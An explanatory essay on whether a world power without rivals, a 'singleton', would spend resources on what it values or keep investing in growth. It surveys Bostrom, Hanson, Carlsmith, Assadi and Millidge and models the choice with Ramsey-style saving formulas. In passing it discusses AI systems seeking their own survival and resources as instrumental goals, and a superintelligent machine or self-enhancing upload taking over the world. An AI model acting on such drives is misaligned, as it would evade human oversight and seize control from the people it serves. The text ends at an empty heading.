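# Whether a world power without rivals would spend its resources on what it values

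## What a singleton is and what it would mean for one to spend

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can unseat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the word this way by 1998, and other writers on the very long-term future have since adopted it. Singletons interest them partly because they worry about competition. Firms, states and species with rivals must put much of what they have into growing and defending themselves, which leaves less for the things they value for their own sake. A singleton has no rivals, so it might be able to spend its wealth on whatever it values instead, though it is less obvious that it would.

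A world power without rivals could hold the Earth, the other planets and every star its ships can reach, with nobody left who could take any of it away. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the matter and energy that a civilisation might gather by colonising space would support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives (human minds running as software). In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) told a story he called somewhat ludicrous, about a religion that comes to dominate the Earth, secures its control with drugs and implanted electrodes, and then sets about turning the cosmos into what it values most. It builds giant ultra-centrifuges that rotate trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god, a cosmic version of the Tibetan prayer wheel. Alternatively, a power might keep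 building more ships and thicker defences, and always postpone spending its resources on what it values.

### Bostrom's definition

The usual definition comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom borrowed the name from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

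Both powers are relative to a domain. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or an alien civilisation within reach. Whether an agency is a singleton therefore depends on its own strength and on who else is within reach, and the agency could be wrong about whether it is one.

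A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, or an upload (a human mind copied into a computer) that enhanced itself and took over the world. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who embraces them, as one agency. A moral code that enforces itself could also create a singleton. If its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate what a whole society does, that society is a singleton. On Bostrom's account, all these singletons share the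 ability to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race in which every side would be better off if all of them held back, but no side dares to do so alone.

A singleton need not be uniform. It can contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may set its policy. A machine singleton could stay almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest alone. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large bureaucracy and tend to expand its own powers. Some would and others might not, and nothing in the definition implies that a singleton would expand automatically.

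Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he calls the singleton hypothesis. He cites the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, as well as technologies such as better surveillance that could make central control easier. He also grants that other technologies, such as cryptography, could make it harder. The historical trend is loose evidence because no singleton has formed yet.

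Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message to a mailing list, described a singleton as a power without external competition, constrained only by physical nature and "self-imposed standards". Unlike the 2005 definition, this one leaves out internal threats, which a power with no outside enemy may still face. He added that such a power could still choose to have a tooth-and-claw ecology inside it. Although a singleton can end competition within its domain, it could let its inhabitants compete without limit, and the pressure to grow and to arm would then fall on them instead.

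The definition also doesn't specify a singleton's goals. Two months later, Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, tied the idea to global efficiency. He argued that a world where colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to get ahead of each other is not a singleton, because the race wastes those resources on a global scale. He added that the hypothesis doesn't specify what goal the efficiency should serve. As an example, he offered the goal of letting humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. Another member of the list, Peter McCluskey, remarked that "noncoercive" and "government" sound odd together. Bostrom (1998) replied that if people lived as uploads, the singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or to stop others by force from forming their own communities.

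In the same exchange, the economist Robin Hanson interpreted Bostrom's idea as Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One could then describe the whole system as optimising something, instead of as a set of agents in conflict. This interpretation is helpful, but it doesn't predict how a singleton would spend its resources, because many arrangements are Pareto-optimal. A world that turns all its matter into happy lives may be Pareto-optimal, and so may one that turns all its matter into starships, if its members want starships.

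According to the entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, "optimising something" requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. A machine with one written objective easily meets that standard. What a republic "wants" is shorthand for what its voters, budget and constitution produce. That shorthand is good enough for asking where the budget goes, but much less reliable for asking what the republic will want in a million years, since its voters may change their minds.

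### Final goals, investing and spending

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates final goals with deliberately strange examples, such as an artificial mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. Its example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Nobody would say that most people have a drive to do this; they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals.

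In the same paper Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek many of the same means, including their own survival, better technology and more resources. If both claims are right, an observer can infer little about a singleton's final goals from its power, and much of its early behaviour may be the same whatever those goals are.

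Resources can serve either kind of goal. To invest is to use resources to gain or protect more resources, and to spend is to use them directly on final goals. For a paperclip maximiser, the mine, the steelworks, the wire-bending factory and the fleet that guards them are all investment. The paperclips are spending. A given ton of steel can go into the factory or into the clips. If a power has resources *R* in some period, invests *I* and spends *S*, then

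*R* = *I* + *S*,

and the hope that people attach to a singleton is that the share *S*/*R* rises once the last rival has gone. A small share need not be a small amount. A power that devoted one millionth of those 10⁸⁵ operations to emulated lives, and everything else to growth and defence, would still support 10⁵² of them.

Calling something spending in this sense does not imply approval of it. Using resources to calculate decimals of pi or make prayer wheels counts, as long as the agent wants these things for their own sake.

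The line between investing and spending is easy to draw for paperclips, because a paperclip is no use for making more paperclips, but it is harder to draw for other goals. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect sleeping children. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent values. Paying the guard counts as investment because the parent doesn't value guarding for its own sake, even though the children it protects are not resources. But Carlsmith points out that the three are often closely linked in the present world, since many people work on behalf of their own values and for their own welfare. A scientist who loves research that also leads to better engines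 is investing and spending at the same time.

Survival is another mixed case. Humans seem to value staying alive for its own sake, as Bostrom notes, while an artificial agent might value survival only as a means to its goals. An asteroid shield would then be partly spending for a human republic, but purely an investment for a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi.

Bostrom's 1997 paper gives a test for telling the two apart, using golf as an example. Somebody who plays golf for fun would presumably give it up if direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres offered much more fun with no ill effects. Somebody who kept playing anyway would value golf itself. We can apply the same test to an expanding power by asking whether it would keep growing if growth no longer served any other goal. A paperclip maximiser would stop, but an agent with power-maximising values, meaning final goals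 that consist in growing and consuming resources, would continue. For such an agent, investing and spending coincide because growth is already what it wants. Carlsmith calls these agents "locusts", though he came to regret the label during the talk's question session.

Such goals appear quite early in the literature. Bostrom listed six candidates, drawn "out of the hat", for what a civilisation might ultimately converge on. Four were pleasure, the average of what present humans would want to want, deep or religious experience, and annihilation (which he included as a possible outcome even where nobody values it). The other two were maximal reproduction and maximal practical utility, under which he placed safety and computational power. Most agents want these things only as means, but here they are treated as ends.

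An outside observer might be unable to tell for a very long time which sort of power was in charge. An agent that values growth for its own sake would probably send out a sphere of probes spreading at some fraction of the speed of light. So would a paperclip maximiser that put off making clips and expanded as hard as it could in order to make more later.

### Four questions about a lone power

An agent that diverts resources to play, art or paperclips may fall behind rivals that don't. This is the core of Bostrom's evolutionary argument for a singleton. A singleton has no rivals, so it should be free to spend without this disadvantage, provided that it keeps the same competition from restarting among its inhabitants.

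A singleton that is free to spend its resources may still do better by waiting. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no competitors would be content with a modest stock of resources. Extra matter and energy could run more computers, support more lives or supply backups and defences. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to delay making a paperclip if putting the same steel into a probe today would bring back enough for a billion paperclips. The same reason may well hold tomorrow, so something else has to explain why it would ever stop waiting.

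Under the 2005 definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy, but doing so may take much of its resources. A power that had to put 99 per cent of its output into deflecting asteroids and keeping its provinces loyal would satisfy the definition and have very little left for anything else. A power with an alien civilisation within reach is not a singleton, but it may have no way of finding out until the two meet. A singleton could therefore arm itself against rivals that don't exist.

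*Are its goals worth spending on?* A singleton that wants only more power would spend its resources on growing, so the end of competition would free nothing for other purposes. If it does want something else, that could still be calculating decimals of pi. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The religion with the ultra-centrifuges would be spending nearly everything it had on what it valued, but most people outside the faith would think it had wasted the stars.

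## Why having no rivals would leave a power free to spend

The main argument that a lone power could afford to spend is about evolution. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, set out to weaken what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has led to minds, reason and better lives so far, it will keep leading somewhere good. He didn't predict that it would go wrong. He argued that *if* free competition tends to eliminate the kinds of life that people value, then only a singleton can stop it. His reasoning has three steps:

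1. Agents that put everything into growing (fitness-maximisers) gain on agents that also do things for their own sake (eudaemonic agents), until they hold nearly all the resources.
2. A country or other local power can protect its eudaemonic agents, but it then grows more slowly than powers that don't, and loses ground to them.
3. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can protect eudaemonic agents even at a high cost in growth.

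### How agents that only grow would take over

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", one of two scenarios Bostrom gave, people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers learn to isolate parts of these minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Firms then sell arithmetic, language and even decisions about one's personal life as services, and an upload that buys them does better than one that does the work itself. Some uploads might choose to keep all their faculties, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time. The result could be an economy far richer and more advanced than ours, with no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom objects to the lack of consciousness, not to the inhabitants being machines. He grants that mental modules might work best in bundles of roughly human size, in which case minds like ours would keep a place, but he sees no compelling reason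 to count on it.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious, but success comes from non-stop drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, games, art and friendship become rare or vanish because they no longer help anyone multiply.

People today spend a great deal on such things and still prosper. Bostrom attributes this to a temporary mismatch. Humans want sex, company and a few children, but have no great desire to maximise their descendants, or many more men would donate sperm. Human children also take about 15 years to mature. For both reasons the economy has been able to outgrow the population. Uploads could copy themselves as adults, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could keep up, because even colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying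 is exponential. Average income would therefore fall towards subsistence.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, gives another reason not to trust recent experience. Technology has changed so quickly that selection has had little time to work. New technologies change which institutions are competitive before the most competitive ones can spread everywhere. If technical progress eventually slows, the most competitive institutions could have time to spread.

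Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean two things here. Fitness-maximisers may take the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents may survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. A small difference in growth rates is enough to shrink their share. Suppose any agent can grow by 2 per cent a year if it invests everything, and eudaemonic agents spend half of what they could invest and so grow by 1 per cent. If they start with 99 per cent of all resources, they will hold less than half within five centuries and less than 1 per cent within ten. By then they will also be about ten thousand times richer than when they started.

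Bostrom considers that outcome a disaster because the fitness-maximisers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned, and the fitness-maximisers, growing faster, would get to most of the rest first. However, a shrinking share isn't always a loss. Bostrom notes that agents with no inner life, such as property-owning robots, could leave everyone else better off if they enlarged the total by enough.

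This argument assumes that play and art are handicaps. But our Pleistocene ancestors did many "useless" things, perhaps because such displays are hard-to-fake signals of health, wealth or strong allies, like a peacock's tail. If future agents need signals too, art might survive competition. Bostrom is sceptical because much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce without sex. An auditor who could inspect an agent directly might also certify its qualities more efficiently, just as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. And some displays aren't worth preserving. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their wealth in public.

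The researcher Beren Millidge challenged the assumption more directly in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk. Human values came out of harsh competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone. Affection and anger at cheats help to hold such groups together, while play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Competition also doesn't have to make everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely and remain very diverse, partly because once one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

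But Millidge thinks that cooperative values evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, deal with one another repeatedly, and lack the computing power to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Future AI systems might not meet these conditions. An agent that could calculate the best moment to betray its partners would have no reason to follow a general rule of honesty. Bostrom accepts that love and play were once adaptive, and doubts only that they must remain so. Millidge's account therefore gives some reason to hope that competition would preserve what people value, but that reason is weakest for the agents in Bostrom's scenarios, which can copy themselves and swap parts of their minds.

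### Why a local power could not protect them

Bostrom's remedy is to reshape the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and how successfully it multiplies. Laws and institutions already shape it to some extent. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be costly, because by assumption outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that firms keep outsourcing where it brings the greatest returns. In the example above, a yearly levy of 1 per cent on the fitness-maximisers' holdings would slow their growth to 1 per cent and hold everyone's share steady. He doubts that a government could prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. He would ban only the most dangerous types and leave harmless ones alone.

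One might think that none of this is necessary. People who value leisure already pay for it, and governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might still fail:

- *Property rights may not hold.* Powerful fitness-maximisers could rob the eudaemonic agents in a coup, or more subtly by influencing legislation. Nobody yet owns most of space, so existing property rights would do nothing to keep it out of their hands.
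- *Values may change.* Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, may turn into fitness-maximisers. Unless at least as many change in the other direction, the eudaemonic population will dwindle even if nobody robs it.
- *The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good.* A million people may all want such life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference. They spend their money on other things, and nobody provides what they all wanted.

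Suppose one country introduces the levy and spends the proceeds on its eudaemonic citizens. The country now grows by 1 per cent a year, while a neighbour that invests everything grows by 2 per cent. The levy has stopped the country's citizens from outgrowing one another by investing more, but the neighbour is now outgrowing the country in the same way.

A simple inequality captures the problem. If a power would grow at rate *g* by investing everything, and it spends a share *s* of its resources, it grows at about *g*(1 − *s*). To keep pace with a rival that grows at rate *h*, it needs *g*(1 − *s*) ≥ *h*, so

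*s* ≤ 1 − *h*/*g*.

If a rival invests everything, a power that is twice as productive can spend half of its resources on what it values without falling behind, while an equally productive power can spend nothing. Bostrom adds that a power that expects to fall behind may cut its eudaemonic programmes well before anyone overtakes it.

The spread of farming may be a historical example of competition forcing people to give up a way of life they valued. According to Assadi, early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even if they preferred their old way of life. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it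 wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

### What a race for the stars would burn

Rivals would lose the most to competition where there is most to win. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to colonise space in which colonists travel as "seeds" between "oases", such as stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. A colony grows there for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Colonists differ in what they want, and the race goes on for so long that only the fastest lineages remain at the front.

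Suppose that a colony has resources *W* left after building a launch site, that each seed costs *C*, and that on average one seed in *A* survives the journey. The colony launches *W*/*C* seeds, and the number that survive is

*G* = *W*/(*CA*).

A lineage at the front spreads as fast as it can while keeping *G* at 1 or more so that it doesn't die out. Hanson showed that at a stable front *G* must equal exactly 1. If colonies regularly produced more than one surviving offspring, some could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead to become the new front. So if one seed in a million survives, each colony turns everything it has into a million seeds to produce one surviving offspring.

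In this model the colonies at the front invest everything, leaving nothing to spend. If those that fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects that might take too long to yield returns, such as collecting most of a star's light. Much of what they leave would have been useful to someone who wasn't in a hurry.

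Bostrom cites the model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton. Strictly, it shows what would happen if nobody enforced property rights in empty oases. Rival powers might agree on such rights by treaty, and a singleton that let its own colonists race would waste resources in the same way. Hanson thought these rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. A singleton would have that problem too, although Bostrom suggests it could send out only colonists who want to obey its laws.

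In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith treats this race as a problem that coordination could solve, because every participant would prefer to go slower. He contrasts it with competition against agents that have power-maximising values, who would reject any deal because they want to burn the resources. Under Hanson's model, the first situation may turn into the second, since he expects selection to leave colonists at the front who "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". A treaty would probably have to be made before then, while the racers still valued something besides racing.

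### Other ways to escape competition

Bostrom claims that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. Assadi, however, says that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

A world government could ban practices that people don't want but that give a competitive edge. Multilateral agreement would achieve the same thing. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. They monitored one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules.

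Powers that could destroy each other find it harder to reach agreements. Each side has reasons to hide its strength, and neither can commit itself to keeping a deal later. If two states agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources accordingly, the first state becomes stronger and nothing stops it from coming back for more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as money held in escrow and "treaty bots", robots that both sides build together to enforce a deal. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the robots. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

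Worldwide coordination strong and stable enough to stop competition would count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, so it is not a counterexample to his claim.

A strong defensive advantage is a real alternative to having no rivals, because it could protect many independent powers at once. If a conflict is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it, a power can let its rivals outgrow it and still keep what it has. Assadi's example is the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers. The sea protected them until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. Distance might protect galaxies in the same way, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years.

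But defence protects only what a power already holds. If the power stops expanding while some stars are still unclaimed, others will take them, and it will be outcompeted in the sense that its share of resources will shrink. Assadi notes that a group could avoid this by competing hard until it was safe and only then turning to what it valued. He traces the idea to a 2012 post by the researcher Carl Shulman.

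Bostrom describes another way eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton to protect them at the start. In a general war over resources, alliances would probably include both eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers. Advanced agents might be able to prove, perhaps through mind-scanning, that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Rival coalitions would bargain for uncommitted members, and some eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the side that went on to win. But the winning alliance would be a singleton, so the war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create one.

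Assadi turns his three routes into a lower bound. If all three are absent, he thinks it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, so its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

He gives no figures of his own. Putting each of the three at 50 per cent gives a bound of 12.5 per cent, and bringing the bound below 1 per cent would require putting each at about 20 per cent. The bound also depends on his assumption that there is no fourth way out. Millidge argues that competition itself favours cooperative values, which might make an evolutionary future more bearable without making it less likely.

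### Permission without a motive

The inequality *s* ≤ 1 − *h*/*g* no longer applies to a singleton, because it has no rival whose growth it must match. It can spend any share of its resources, including none. Bostrom's argument explains why a singleton that wanted to protect love, play and art could do so where a local power with the same wishes might fail, but the argument has no premise about what a singleton wants. Assadi states in a footnote that a world government wouldn't necessarily prevent an evolutionary future but would at least make it possible to avoid one.

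A power without rivals would also be free to waste its resources. Just as rivals put pressure on a state that spends too much on art, they put pressure on one that ruins its economy. Other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. Bostrom acknowledged in 2005 that a bad singleton would face none of this. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warned that a totalitarian world government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. It might even prefer stagnation, since avoiding all change is a simple way to stay in power.

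Hanson made a similar point about politics in *Will World Government Rot?*. As outside threats weaken, political factions become freer to fight one another and to seek rents, which means competing for existing wealth instead of producing more. Governments also become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. If rulers want power only as a means to something else, entrenchment is an investment, and resources once used to compete with foreign rivals would go into holding off domestic ones.

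In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson asked what purposes a much stronger form of government would serve. He hoped that societies would use it to correct cultural drift, in which their norms move away from what helps them survive, but he admitted that most might use it for something else. Millidge is similarly doubtful about slack, the room to depart from the most competitive strategy. He thinks it mostly produces random drift, often towards strange things that nobody really values. This is a serious worry for a singleton with no settled goals, but less so for one that knows what it wants and can hold on to those goals, since it could use the slack deliberately.

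Bostrom's wartime alliance suggests one way to establish a motive in advance. Its eudaemonic members bargain for their security before the victory, and permanent commitments hold the other members to the deal afterwards. An alliance of only fitness-maximisers would be just as free after winning, but it could go on building ships.

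## When a power that wants something else would stop investing

A power without rivals can spend as much as it likes, but it can often get more of what it wants by investing first. How long it should invest depends on how fast its resources multiply and how much time is left. It also depends on the risk of losing those resources before it spends them and, if it values paperclips, on whether the billionth matters to it as much as the first. Economists have studied the same choice for nations since the 1920s, and the simplest version can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

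### A fixed end date

In a simple model, a power owns a stock *k* of mines, factories and ships that produces *gk* of output each year. It can reinvest that output, which adds to the stock, or spend it on its final goal. It knows that everything will end in year *T*, and it wants to spend as much as possible in total on that goal before then.

A unit of output that the power spends today counts as one unit. A unit that it reinvests in year *t* joins the stock and yields *g* units in each of the *T* − *t* years that remain, or *g*(*T* − *t*) in all. That is more than 1 until 1/*g* years before the end. The best plan is therefore to reinvest everything until then and to spend everything afterwards. (In the early years the power can also reinvest the yield, which makes waiting still more attractive but doesn't move the date of the switch.)

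If *g* is 2 per cent and the end comes in year 1,000, the power spends nothing for 950 years and all its output for the last 50. It spends a total of about 178 million times its starting stock. If it spent all its output from the first year, the total would be 20 times the starting stock, and if it always spent half, about 22,000 times. Small errors in timing make fairly little difference. Switching 50 years too early loses about a quarter of the maximum, but switching in year 500 loses about 99.9 per cent of it.

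Control theorists call such a plan "bang-bang" because it switches a control from one extreme to the other. The forum post *Toy problem* derives nearly the same switching date for growth that compounds once a day. When the horizon is short, the best plan can be never to invest, as is the case with growth of 1 per cent a day and 100 days left. The post also covers slower growth, in which each day of investment adds a fixed amount to capacity instead of a percentage. The best plan is then to invest for the first half of the time and produce for the second.

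All this assumes that the power can spend its output but not the capital that produces it. If it could melt its factories down into paperclips without loss, it would do even better to keep building factories until the last day and then melt them all down.

### The risk of losing everything first

A real power wouldn't know its end date. One reader of *Toy problem* compared this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where players who develop their cities for too long may be unprepared when an attack comes. Another suggested handling the uncertainty by giving less weight to later rewards.

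To do this, let *d* be the hazard rate, the chance per year that the power loses everything. Its chance of still existing after *t* years is e^(−*dt*), so a unit reinvested with *n* years to go has an expected yield of *g*(1 − e^(−*dn*))/*d*. Setting this equal to 1 gives the length of the spending phase:

*n* = −ln(1 − *d*/*g*)/*d*.

With *g* at 2 per cent and *d* at 1 per cent, the spending phase lasts about 69 years, so it begins in year 931 instead of 950. If *d* rises to 1.9 per cent, the phase lasts about 158 years. Once *d* is as high as *g*, reinvesting is never better than spending, so the power should spend everything from the start.

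Huong (2020), in *Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity*, proved that this all-or-nothing plan is the only optimal one in an equivalent model of a national economy. In that model, *d* is the growth rate of the labour force, which spreads capital over more workers, plus the rate at which society discounts later consumption. A constant hazard has the same effect as that discount.

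Under this plan, a power facing a hazard rate of 1 per cent has about 1 chance in 11,000 of lasting until year 931, so it will almost certainly perish without having made a single paperclip. The plan still maximises expected spending because, if the power does survive, its stock will have grown about 120 million times over. Its expected spending is about 11,000 times the starting stock, compared with twice the starting stock if it spent all its output from the first year.

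Few people would accept that gamble on behalf of a country. One reason is that a country 120 million times richer would not be 120 million times better off. (A country could also use part of its output as a safety budget to lower the hazard rate, which the model takes as given.)

### When each further unit is worth less

A paperclip maximiser values every clip equally, but most things people want have diminishing returns. A first meal keeps somebody alive, while a fifth that day is hardly worth having.

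Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, used this fact to work out how much of its income a nation should save. One of his results, now called the Ramsey rule, comes from asking whether a power could improve its plan by spending one unit less this year and spending the proceeds next year. The unit earns a return *g* in the meantime, but there is a chance *d* that the power won't survive to use it. If the power's spending is rising, an additional unit will also be worth less next year than it is now. On the best plan these effects cancel out, so that

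*g* = *d* + *η* × (growth rate of spending).

The number *η* measures how fast returns diminish. If *η* is 1, a 1 per cent rise in spending makes an additional unit of spending worth 1 per cent less, and each doubling of spending is equally valuable however rich the power already is. Ramsey objected to discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that the chance of extinction acts as a discount rate even for someone who shares that objection.

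With diminishing returns of this kind, spending nothing for 950 years is never a power's best plan, because the first few units spent in any of those years would be worth an enormous amount. The power instead spends part of its output from the start and raises its spending at a steady rate of (*g* − *d*)/*η*. The table shows the share of output a power would spend if *g* is 2 per cent and the end comes in year 1,000, with *η* set to 1 for the two powers with diminishing returns. Those two can also use up their stock, so their share can exceed 100 per cent.

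| Year | Every unit counts equally, no hazard | Diminishing returns, no hazard | Diminishing returns, 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 500 | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 900 | 0% | 50% | 79% |
| 950 | 100% | 100% | 127% |

A hazard rate of 1 per cent changes the date when the paperclip maximiser stops investing by only 19 years in a thousand, but it raises the other power's initial spending from 5 per cent of output to 50 per cent. Ramsey described the same pattern for a person with a long but finite life, who saves at first and does the "splashing" later. He also noted that such a person saves less than someone who lives for ever.

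When the end is very far away, the share that a power reinvests settles close to (*g* − *d*)/(*ηg*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates this share for a return of 5 per cent a year, using values from three economists' work on climate change. William Nordhaus's values imply reinvesting 40 per cent of output, William Cline's 67 per cent and Nicholas Stern's 98 per cent. The entry calls Stern's figure "outlandish", especially because the formula gives the same figure however poor the society is. Stern's values differ from Nordhaus's only in the discount rate, which is 0.1 per cent a year instead of 3 per cent. A very safe and patient power may therefore spend something from the start and still reinvest nearly everything.

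Some humane goals don't have diminishing returns. A power might value each additional happy life as much as the one before. It would then follow the paperclip maximiser's plan, and would create nobody for 950 years if that let it create more people in the last 50.

### Goals that can be satisfied and goals that can't wait

Ramsey assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that an economy can reach or approach, which he called "Bliss". A nation should save enough to get there eventually, but it shouldn't save its whole income, because people on the way there matter too. His rule for striking the balance is that

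savings × value of an additional pound spent = Bliss − present enjoyment.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple explanation. If a nation saves *z* pounds a year and then spends one pound more than planned, it reaches Bliss 1/*z* of a year later. For that extra time, it loses the difference between the enjoyment it would have at Bliss and its present enjoyment. On the best plan, this loss equals the benefit of spending the additional pound.

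The rule can require a lot of saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. But the gap on the right-hand side shrinks as the nation gets richer, and once it closes, the nation has no more reason to save.

A singleton whose goals can be satisfied would gradually stop investing in the same way. If it wanted to give a fixed population the best lives possible, and this took a hundred times its present output, it could get there in about 230 years by growing 2 per cent a year. After that it might use the rest of the galaxy only as insurance. But it might need a lot of insurance. Ramsey thought the most serious factor he had neglected was the possibility of wars and earthquakes, which could destroy a nation's savings as well as the interest on them.

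A power whose goals have no limit always has a use for more resources, so it stops investing only when time is running out or when growth becomes too slow to justify the risk of waiting.

An impatient power values a paperclip less only because it comes later. In the model, impatience has the same effect as a hazard rate, so a power that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year will not reinvest at a return of 2 per cent, however long it expects to last. If its goals also have diminishing returns, it will use up its capital. Ramsey found that a community of this kind would borrow as much as it could while its consumption fell towards bare subsistence. A singleton would have no outside lender, but it could let its factories wear out.

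A singleton might also contain both patient and impatient members. Ramsey considered a society of families that discount the future at different rates, and concluded that it would eventually divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". If a singleton left investment to its members, the patient ones would come to own most of its wealth, and the singleton as a whole would look more and more patient.

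A power might also keep putting off investment if its discount rate isn't constant. For example, it might discount heavily over the next 50 years and only slightly after that. It would then plan to spend now and start investing in 50 years, but when the date arrived it would want to delay again. Ramsey kept the rate constant to avoid such disagreements between generations.

### How growth slows down in space

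A power can't grow at 2 per cent a year for long. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. A power that began with one star and grew at 2 per cent a year would need all of them in about 2,450 years, when its fastest ships would still be in our part of the Milky Way. Long before then, the speed of its ships would limit how fast it could grow.

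A sphere that expands at a constant speed for a time *t* reaches a volume proportional to *t*³. If a power had a total time *T* and could not expand and spend at once, it would want to maximize *t*³(*T* − *t*), which means expanding for the first three quarters of the time and spending for the last quarter. This assumes that resources are evenly spread and that nothing goes wrong.

After *t* years, such a sphere grows at a rate of 3/*t* per year, which is 3 parts in a million after a million years. Even a tiny hazard rate can then make further expansion not worth the wait. A power with one chance in a million per year of losing everything should stop expanding after 3 million years at the latest, because its growth rate will have fallen to its hazard rate by then. That is too early to reach NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, which *A causal limit to communication within an expanding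 cosmological civilization* (2022) gives as the nearest large galaxy outside our own group.

A patient paperclip maximiser might therefore settle for a few galaxies. But this calculation assumes that the whole power must either expand or spend, and that one disaster could destroy all of it. A power spread over many stars might lose only a few at a time, and might be able to expand without using much of what it already had.

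### Shulman's case for expanding first

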